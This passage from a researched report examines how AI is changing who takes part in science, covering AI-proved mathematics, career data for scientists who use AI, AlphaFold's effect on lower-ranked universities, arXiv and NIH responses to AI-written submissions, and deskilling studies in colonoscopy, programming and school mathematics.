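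Their definition of "solution" is stricter than most people's, and it would be odd to say that the Riemann hypothesis is still unsolved. But they are right that people still have work to do after the checker has finished. Sometimes that work is quick. Experts had unpacked the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within two weeks, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A month later, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, which superseded the earlier theorem, though the ideas in the earlier proof may still be useful.

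AI is also starting to play a part in judging which problems are important. Leech and his co-authors report that the October papers include apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems drew up that list. A journalist or investor who quotes the figure is therefore relying on an AI-generated ranking.

For now, AI companies want mathematicians' approval. Under the Clay Institute's rules, as TVP World describes them, a prizewinning proof must appear in an approved academic outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, so it doesn't need to meet these requirements. But a company that uses mathematics to advertise its models gains more if respected mathematicians say that the problems were hard and the proofs are good. After the criticism in September, OpenAI used recommendations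 from an independent advisory group of mathematicians for its October release.

This gives leading mathematicians some influence over how companies publish, though apparently little over which problems they choose. If the gradual disempowerment argument is right, even that influence will shrink as investors learn to accept a Lean certificate and an AI-made ranking instead. It also depends on already having a reputation. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), experts expect the upheaval to affect students most, especially graduate students about to join the profession, who have not yet built a reputation.

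## Getting into professional science: junior researchers, poorer universities and preprint servers

Graduate students in other sciences also have to build a reputation while AI takes over some of the work that beginners usually do. They and researchers at poorer universities have more standing than a Zooniverse volunteer, but far less money and influence than a professor at Harvard, so they count as ordinary people here. So far, scientists who use AI have advanced faster in their careers, but their papers list fewer junior authors. One free AI tool may have helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in the best journals. A flood of AI-written papers has made it harder for newcomers to post a first paper on arXiv, the main website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share work before peer review.

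### The careers of scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods instead of just using them.

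Nobody could read that many papers, so Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. To test it, they had three experts judge each of 220 papers per field. The experts nearly always agreed, and the model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means finding every AI paper and flagging no others. It identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the period came before chatbots, so the AI was usually an older kind that finds patterns in data.

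Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure promotion, the researchers treated a paper's last author as the project's leader, as is usual in these fields, and counted scientists as junior until they had led a project. Juniors who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for other juniors. They were also more likely to lead one at all (45% compared with about 40%), though this difference was statistically weak in some fields.

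An earlier version of the study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), gave quite different figures for careers.

| AI users or AI papers compared with others | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 1.7 times as many | 3.0 times as many |
| Citations | 3.2 times as many | 4.8 times as many |
| Time before leading a project | about 4 years less | 1.4 years less |
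| Junior authors per paper | 36% fewer | 31% fewer |
| Range of topics ("knowledge extent") | 5.0% smaller | 4.6% smaller |

The two versions used different selections of papers, and the share classed as AI papers was about twice as large in the earlier one. The career advantage evidently depends a lot on such choices, so the threefold figure is rough. The last two rows hardly changed between versions.

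### Whether AI caused the success

Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had ever published an AI paper as an AI user, and this favours prolific people. Suppose AI helps nobody, and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using it. Someone with n papers then has a probability of

1 − 0.9925ⁿ

of counting as a user. That is 2% for a person with 3 papers and 36% for a person with 60. The "users" would have published far more than everyone else on average, although AI had done nothing for them. Similarly, someone who gives up science after two years has had little time to write an AI paper, so AI users will tend to be people who stayed.

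To reduce this problem, Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked alike, and the AI users still did better. But a student in a rich laboratory may be more likely both to learn AI and to get a good job, and publication records would not fully show that. The researchers accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other causes. AI probably helps, since it speeds up analysis, but the study can't show by how much.

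It is also weaker evidence about chatbots than about older AI. *Quo Vadis?* cites estimates that by September 2024 AI was helping to write up to 22% of computer science papers and up to about 9% of mathematics papers. If other sciences are similar, many recent papers in the "non-AI" group were written with help from a chatbot that their abstracts don't mention.

### Fewer junior authors on each paper

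AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior authors, compared with 2.89 on other papers. The difference in established authors was much smaller, with 3.58 on AI papers and 4.01 on others. Juniors mostly do the entry-level work of running experiments and analysing data, according to authors' statements about their own contributions. One likely reason AI papers have fewer juniors is that AI can do much of this analysis.

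The type of study may matter too. A paper that analyses existing data needs fewer people than one that involves growing cells for a year, whether or not anyone uses AI. Comparing AI papers with other computational papers would show how much of the gap comes from AI itself.

Each paper can have fewer juniors without the number of juniors in science falling. If AI led scientists to publish 45% more papers, the total number of junior places on them would stay about the same, because 1.45 × 1.99 is roughly 2.89. But we can't infer the number of junior jobs from those places, because one doctoral student can be an author on four papers, and a department can admit fewer students while publishing more. To know whether AI is making it harder to enter science, we would need to track how many research assistants laboratories hire and how many doctoral students they admit.

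Studies of young workers across the labour market have mixed findings. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026).

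Universities take on doctoral students partly to train them, so a professor may keep a student even if a program could do the student's work. A research assistant on a one-year contract has less protection, because the professor hired the assistant to get the work done and may find a software subscription cheaper.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Juniors also need a topic on which they can make a name. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover less ground than other papers, using a measure they call *knowledge extent*. A language model turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 papers at random, averaged their coordinates to find the centre, c, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

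KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. On a flat map with three papers at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), the centre is (1, 1) and the farthest paper is 2 away, so KE = 2. In each field they did this 1,000 times for AI papers and 1,000 times for other papers. The median for AI papers was 4.63% smaller.

The 4.63% figure measures a distance that depends on the most unusual paper in each sample, not a drop in the number of topics scientists study, although a second measure also showed AI papers bunching together. More importantly, it compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. When fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, the rest can still cover everything they covered before. AI papers may also look alike partly because so many of their abstracts contain phrases such as "neural network".

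The basic finding is still plausible, because AI needs data. Scientists used AI much more on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's funding made almost no difference. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people were working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. A doctoral student who chooses a rare disease with 50 recorded patients can't use AI in the same way as one who chooses a common cancer, and may look less productive when both apply for the same job.

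AI can also have the opposite effect when it supplies the missing data. In July 2021, biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* reports that they continued to determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate, but that research moved towards proteins few people had studied before.

### AlphaFold and lower-ranked universities

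The predictions that ended Foldit's original task were also useful to biologists with little money. Before AlphaFold, working out a protein's shape usually meant turning it into a crystal and firing X-rays at it. In *AI-qualizing Science*, Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) put the cost at $250,000 for an easier human protein, with a 25% success rate, and $1 million for a difficult one, with a 10% success rate. They examined whether removing some of that cost had helped universities outside the elite.

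Researchers ranked 500 universities by citations in biomedical research, then split them into four groups that had each produced about a quarter of the universities' papers in 17 leading journals from 2013 to 2018. The top group had only 12 universities, the next two had 36 and 88, and the bottom group had 364.

In structural biology, the study of protein shapes, the bottom group's share rose from just over 24% to nearly 29% in the two years after the first AlphaFold appeared in late 2018, and reached 30% by 2023. In other protein research, its share did not change until AlphaFold 2, then rose from 26% to 30% in two years. A later version of *AI-qualizing Science* reports that the gain was up to five percentage points within two years of AlphaFold's public release, and that lower-ranked universities came to depend less on partners at top-ranked ones.

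Lower-ranked universities might have been improving anyway, so the researchers made two comparisons. They looked at protein papers in less prestigious journals, where a general improvement should also have appeared. They also looked at papers on other subjects in the same 17 journals, because editors who had become more open to lower-ranked universities would presumably have accepted more of their papers on those subjects too. The shares stayed the same in both, which makes it more likely that something specific to leading protein research had changed.

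But the bottom group gained a larger share of a much smaller total. Structural biology fell from about a quarter of the 4,000 papers in these journals in 2013 to about a tenth of the 2,800 in 2024, or from about 1,000 papers to 280. If we ignore the complications of joint papers, the bottom group's 24% share in 2013 was about 240 papers, and its 30% share in 2024 was about 84. The lower-ranked universities therefore probably published fewer of these papers, and the leading ones lost even more.

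The best-funded laboratories may have moved on to other questions. If so, their share of papers on other subjects should have risen. It didn't noticeably rise, but the possibility makes the result less impressive than the headline figure.

The lower-ranked universities in the study are not necessarily poor. The bottom group runs from 137th to 500th in the world, so it includes many universities with well-equipped laboratories. The study cannot show what happened at the thousands of universities ranked below 500th.

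### Whether free release explains the gain

DeepMind released the AlphaFold 2 software and a first set of predictions for free in July 2021, and the database later grew to more than 200 million proteins. That timing fits the gain in other protein research, but most of the gain in structural biology came earlier. Divakaruni and colleagues found that few papers mentioned or cited AlphaFold or similar tools until the database appeared, and that the proportion in structural biology then rose to 30% by 2023. Something else must explain much of the earlier rise. One candidate is cryo-electron microscopy, a way of photographing frozen proteins that was spreading in the same years.

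Free release is a reasonable explanation for the later gain, especially given what happened in AI research itself. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) studied the years after 2012, when progress in AI began to require expensive computing. The 50 highest-ranked universities published more at leading AI conferences than their earlier record predicted, while those ranked 201st to 300th published eight fewer papers. Many of the methods were public, but universities had to pay for the computing themselves. With AlphaFold, DeepMind had already done the computing, and a biologist could look up the answer.

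AlphaFold 2 was both free and good, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. AlphaFold 3 might offer a test. When DeepMind announced it in May 2024, outsiders could at first use it only through a website with a daily limit. If lower-ranked universities gained less in the research that needed version 3, that would suggest open release matters. The unreleased models that solved famous mathematical problems are a more extreme case, since lower-ranked universities could not use them at all.

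Even when tools are free, researchers can face other barriers. Google's leaders wrote in Fortune (2026) that more than a third of the researchers who use AlphaFold work in low- and middle-income countries, though those countries have over four fifths of the world's population. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that researchers in some places can't count on electricity or an internet connection, and that most AI systems work best in English. Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*, use the example of AlphaFold to argue that poorer countries need sustained investment as well as access.

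### The equalizer paradox

Eads and Dokshin argue in *Fault Lines*, a paper on quantitative social science, that the hierarchy AI might flatten also affects who can get AI, who can use it without losing respect, and whose work other researchers reward. They call this the *equalizer paradox*. People who hope AI will help disadvantaged researchers catch up assume that those researchers are behind mainly because they lack money and technical skill, which Eads and Dokshin say overlooks how other people treat them.

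They divide inequality into three levels. The first is *access*. A basic chatbot subscription is cheap, but running AI agents for long periods would strain many social scientists' budgets.

The second level is *use*. Two people with the same subscription may not feel equally free to use it. Eads and Dokshin cite a study of software engineers in which others judged people who used AI to be less competent, and this penalty was about twice as large for women as for men. Other research found that women were about 25% less likely than men to use AI. A woman whose colleagues already doubt her statistics has good reason to avoid a tool that would make them doubt her more.

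The third level is *returns*, meaning what people get for their work. In a study of 2.1 million preprints, researchers who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background, and non-native English speakers gained most. Yet other evidence suggests that Western authors still benefit more from using AI, which can correct an author's English but can't make reviewers take an unfamiliar university seriously.

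Higher output also raises expectations. Suppose hiring committees now want eight papers instead of four, because AI has made most applicants faster. A researcher with a heavy teaching load who goes from four papers to six is now less likely to get the job, despite being more productive. Early success then brings more success. Eads and Dokshin cite a Dutch study of young researchers who had applied for the same grants. Those who scored just high enough to win received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as nearly identical applicants who just missed out.

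The AlphaFold study is some evidence against the paradox, because lower-ranked universities increased their share of papers in leading journals, and such papers are a return. AlphaFold may have been easier to benefit from than a chatbot, because everyone could see the same predictions and nobody thinks less of a biologist for looking up a protein. The paradox is more convincing for tools that cost more the more people use them, or that make colleagues suspect the user of cheating. The figures on women's reputations come from software engineers, and scientists may judge each other differently.

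### How AI-written papers made arXiv harder to enter

A researcher outside the famous universities can post a paper on arXiv if arXiv accepts it. The site holds nearly three million papers, and in its main subjects many people read a paper there long before a journal publishes it. Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, about twice the monthly number in 2020, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Volunteer moderators have to handle the doubtful submissions.

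arXiv's first response was to restrict the papers that are easiest to fake. In October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv said that AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write", 404 Media reported. Many of the reviews were little more than annotated lists of references. arXiv did not consider this a new rule, The Decoder explains, because it had never officially accepted these papers, though moderators had often let them through.

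A review article used to be a sensible first project for someone with no laboratory, since it mainly takes reading and judgment. An outsider can still write one, but a journal or conference now has to accept it before arXiv will post it.

Until 21 January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough for a first submission to arXiv. Since then, newcomers have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, Jones (2026) reported in Science. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish to arXiv" (Library Learning Space, 2026).

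People without an institution already needed a personal endorsement, so the rule changed little for them, but they now compete with more people for endorsers' attention. A new doctoral student can ask a supervisor, while an amateur has to write to strangers, some of whom refuse all such requests. Monperrus, a computer scientist who receives more requests because of generative AI, has published his conditions, though few other endorsers are likely to be as clear. He wants a full draft and a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity, and he runs the draft through an automated AI review.

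According to arXiv's help page *Math Endorsement*, mathematicians get an automatic endorsement only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. An amateur without an institutional address would have to ask somebody for an endorsement, even after writing a paper with Terence Tao. Someone like Liam Price could ask one of his co-authors, but an amateur who had worked alone would have to find a mathematician first.

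In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes telling arXiv that its endorsement rule was unfair to people outside institutions and proposing a provisional form of submission that arXiv staff could review. The researcher then disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and says arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. This is one side of one case. The proposal seems sensible, although someone would have to pay the extra reviewers.

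arXiv also requires every paper to have an English version. Idrissi, who describes an uproar among mathematicians, calls this a soft ban on publishing in other languages. arXiv accepts machine translations if they are faithful, so AI makes the rule easier to follow, but authors still have to know English well enough to spot a mistranslated theorem.

arXiv has also started to punish careless use of AI more consistently. Authors now risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear proof that nobody checked what a model wrote, such as references to papers that don't exist, or a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors will then have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before the restriction ends.

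This rule is fairer to outsiders than the endorsement rule, because it depends on what people submit and applies to professors as well. It cannot replace endorsement, because moderators must first find the mistakes, and better chatbots make fewer obvious ones. Without any filter, honest newcomers would also suffer, because readers would become wary of strangers, as specialists do when they are sent long AI-written proofs. arXiv therefore has a good reason to screen newcomers, but whether they know an endorser is a poor test of the quality of their work.

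### Limits on grant applications

Funders have the same problem with proposals. In September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, began limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year. It had found that some people were using AI to submit large numbers of applications, including one who sent more than 40 in a single round. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written.

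A limit on proposals per person mainly restricts people who apply a lot. If a well-known professor sends 40 proposals and a new lecturer sends one, the lecturer's is one of 41. With a limit of six, it is one of seven, and reviewers have more time to read it. The limit could still hurt a junior researcher who needs many attempts to win a first grant, but few people write more than six serious proposals in a year without help.

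It doesn't help people without an institution, because the agency gives nearly all its research grants to organisations. An amateur with a good idea for an experiment would still need a university or company to apply for the money.

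## Loss of skill among people who work with AI

Newcomers to research still have to learn to do the work and to tell good results from bad ones. AI may make that harder to learn, and experienced people who rely on it may get worse at working alone. The best evidence comes from fields other than research. In one much-discussed study, doctors who had started using AI to help find growths in patients' bowels found fewer than before when they worked without it. Later studies of doctors have not confirmed this, but randomised experiments with programmers and school students show that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from the task than they would have without AI.

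### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in more of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals track the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

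*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study mainly compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

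| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in 39 more of the 648 patients. The rate fell in all four centres, but the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

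Nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose by 74%. The new patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not check whether busier doctors had hurried, because they had no record of how long each inspection took.

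The last column of the table somewhat supports this explanation. Even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier, although AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. The drop could be chance, but a heavier workload or a change in patients would also lower the later rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had got used to AI and did worse than normal without it. The study can't show which explanation is right.

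Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget 28 years of practice. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance on AI. A doctor used to AI pointing things out may look less carefully when it is off.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for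 differences between patients, their rate after AI was about the same as their rate before it.

The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Within the Norwegian study's margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI.

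That is less reassuring about the beginners, who might have improved more over those months if they had never used AI. The trial had no comparison group that went without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a three-year Japanese study in which doctors' detection rate without AI did not fall, and those already good at finding adenomas got better. The study covered only one centre, and its authors included developers of the AI. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often when the AI was off. AI may have drawn their attention to small, mostly harmless growths.

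AI may make experienced doctors less attentive during the months they use it, but nobody has shown that they permanently lose their skill.

### An experiment with programmers

Random assignment gives better evidence about cause. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of Python code for running several operations at once, and gave an AI assistant to half of them, chosen at random. None had used Trio before, but all wrote Python at least once a week. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, which the assistant could write in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

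The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that worked without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user did worse than roughly three quarters of the other group. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could be chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it.

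Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix the mistakes | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
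| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. Asking for explanations seems not to have harmed learning. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the ones who asked good questions may have been keener or better programmers. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from only two people.

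The experiment lasted about an hour, and the participants received a flat fee, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it at work. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to do more harm to learning, because they need even less from the user.

### An experiment with school students

To find out whether the type of AI help matters, researchers have to assign the type at random too. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did so with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and they took an exam with no help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third group had a tutoring version of it. The researchers had given the tutoring version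 the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring version | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or about five marks out of 100. The drop was 0.2 standard deviations, much smaller than in the experiment with programmers. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and had no measurable effect on exam scores.

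The plain chatbot was also often wrong. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors might have taught students wrong methods, but copying is the more likely cause of their lost marks, because they lost about as many on topics where its reasoning was usually sound as on topics where it was usually faulty. If so, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and students might copy from it even more.

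The students did not notice the effect. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. People may therefore need an unaided test to discover that they are learning less with AI.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and trusting a wrong answer

These studies are about different problems. An experienced doctor can lose a skill, a student may never acquire it, and someone who keeps it can still accept a machine's wrong answer. In each case the person gets worse at judging what AI produces.

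Suppose the hypothetical museum's program misidentifies 50 of 1,000 beetles. A curator checks every beetle and catches 80% of the mistakes, so 10 get through. If the curator gets out of practice and catches only 60%, 20 get through. If the curator is just as skilled but trusts the program enough to look closely at only half the beetles, 30 get through. If the curator retires and the successor never learned to identify beetles, all 50 get through, though the museum could still say, as in the other cases, that a person had checked the results.

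A curator who is out of practice can practise again, but misplaced trust may be harder to correct, because knowing about the danger doesn't always help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained to use AI critically. People can also trust a machine too little. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%.

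The failure to learn takes longest to show. While the old curator is still at work, the museum's identifications are as good as ever, so nobody has a reason to check what the successor knows. By the time the museum discovers that the successor hasn't learned to identify beetles, it may have nobody left who can teach the skill.

### The apprenticeship argument

According to the apprenticeship argument, junior researchers develop much of their judgement by doing routine work, which is the work that AI takes over first. A laboratory that automates this work gets results sooner, but in ten years it may have too few people who can tell whether its results are right.

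A doctoral student who measures how well 200 battery materials conduct electricity is doing dull work, but learns what a normal measurement looks like and becomes suspicious of an odd one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what people learn this way: which chemicals vary between suppliers, and which published recipes work only after some adjustment. An experienced researcher can recognise a result that looks too clean without being able to say exactly why. Scientists rarely write such things down, so neither a student nor a language model can learn them from papers.

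Bisht and colleagues use this to argue that AI is not ready to do science alone. It also strengthens the apprenticeship argument, because as long as machines lack this knowledge, science needs people who have it. The experiment with programmers supports that argument too, since the people who had to fix their own mistakes became better at finding them. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment when warning that over-reliance on AI could deskill scientists, especially junior ones.

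A laboratory may have little reason to prevent this loss of skill. Training a student slows its work, and the student usually leaves after a few years and takes the skill elsewhere. Each laboratory could then automate its routine work and hope to hire people other laboratories had trained.

Not all routine work teaches judgement. A student may learn a lot from the first 20 measurements and almost nothing from the last 100. If AI did those 100, the student could spend the time working out why three of the first 20 looked strange. The argument that AI causes a loss of skill is strongest where a laboratory automates the whole task, including the strange cases, or stops taking on students. AI papers list fewer junior authors, though that doesn't prove there are fewer junior jobs.

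Machines may acquire the judgement themselves. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best models were improving very quickly at choosing experiments. If they became reliable judges of results too, science could remain accurate without apprentices. But people would have to accept its claims without being able to assess them, and would have little epistemic authority left.

### Whether this affects who takes part in research

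None of these studies measured whether researchers or volunteers took part less. The Polish doctors went on doing colonoscopies, and the programmers and students did their assigned tasks. None of the experiments followed people over the years it takes to train a scientist. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what those people could do without AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

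Any effect on participation is therefore an inference. Loss of skill doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people taking part, and that number may even rise, since tools that do the difficult part attract beginners. Loss of skill is more likely to reduce people's say over results. For example, a birdwatcher who can identify a species only with an app has no basis for overruling the app.

Liam Price and Wouter van Doorn are amateurs who use chatbots for mathematics. Price could contribute a proof but not judge it. Van Doorn studies the AI's ideas, much like the two programmers with the highest quiz scores, and can defend his results. The experiments suggest that people who use AI as he does keep learning, but that many people won't use it that way unless something makes them.

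### The comparison with long division

People stopped doing long division by hand when they got calculators, and mathematics did not suffer. Shen and Tamkin mention a similar change in accounting, where software took over the calculations and accountants moved on to finding better tax strategies. Perhaps losing skill at finding adenomas or debugging code will do as little harm. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies found that AI raised detection rates whatever the doctor's skill. If the AI is always running, patients have little reason to care how well their doctor would do without it.

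This is a good reply when the machine is almost never wrong or when something else can check it. Nobody needs to redo a calculator's sums, and a mathematician can let Lean check the steps of a formal proof.

The comparison fails when only a skilled person would notice the machine's mistakes. It took someone who knew Colombia's mammals to see that an AI model had mistaken a marsupial for a relative of the raccoon. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, which the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use less so that they could still fly when it failed.

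The comparison with calculators also fails when people need the old skill to learn the new one. Someone who is bad at long division can still become good at geometry, but a programmer who has never tracked down a bug will struggle to supervise an AI that writes code. Also, a calculator keeps working for decades, while a company can withdraw a model that a laboratory depends on.

AI is far more reliable now than the chatbot those students used in 2023, so the comparison with calculators will fit more tasks each year. But as mistakes become rarer, people get less practice at catching them. If a program misidentifies one beetle in 10,000, a trainee who checks 50 a day will see a mistake about once every 200 working days.

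## Policies that could keep people taking part

A museum could slip a few known mistakes into each day's beetles to give the trainee practice, but it would do this only if it thought people still needed to be able to catch the program's errors. Other policies for keeping people in research also depend on what people are there for. In October 2026 Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an answer to that question and used it to decide which tasks researchers should hand to AI.

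### Heidari and Mohseni's test

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. They think people would and should use its vaccines, but nobody could say why a vaccine worked, or carry on the work if the oracle went away. They assume that AI already does the core tasks of science better than people, so that their argument will still hold as models improve.

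They conclude that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", which people pursue for their own ends. To understand a claim, people must be able to explain and challenge it, and they must keep the skills to work without any particular AI system. Understanding is collective because no single person grasps a whole field, and it lasts only if each generation passes it on. People's ends matter because facts alone don't settle which questions are worth asking.

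Their test for giving a task to AI has two parts:

1. *Human understanding.* The scientific community can still understand, defend and contest the results independently, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. *Human direction.* Accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

A team reviewing 5,000 studies to learn whether a drug works can let AI find the studies and discard the irrelevant ones, because the understanding comes mainly from weighing the studies together. The researchers must still decide what the evidence shows, and one of them must be named as responsible for the conclusion. A student on the team should search and sort without AI until competent at it. In ethnography, however, the researcher's relationship with the people in the study is the method, so replacing the researcher with AI would change the study as well as speed it up.

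Heidari and Mohseni also disclose how they used AI. Heidari wrote the thesis and the first draft without it, but Claude suggested the wording of the two-part test and drafted several later passages. This is consistent with the test as long as Heidari and Mohseni can defend the argument without help.

### Verified and understood findings

AI may produce correct results faster than people can make sense of them, so Heidari and Mohseni want papers to carry labels. A finding is *verified* if someone has checked it by an accepted method, such as repeating the experiment or running a formal proof through Lean. It is *understood* if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Authors reporting a result that AI found would have to state whether anyone can explain why it holds, and authors would also have to disclose any unexplained results they relied on. Funders would pay people to explain such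 results, starting with the results that would do the most damage if they failed.

Reviewers can enforce these labels fairly easily, because they can expose a false claim to understand a proof by asking a few questions about it. By contrast, nobody can see whether a researcher asked a chatbot before forming an opinion.

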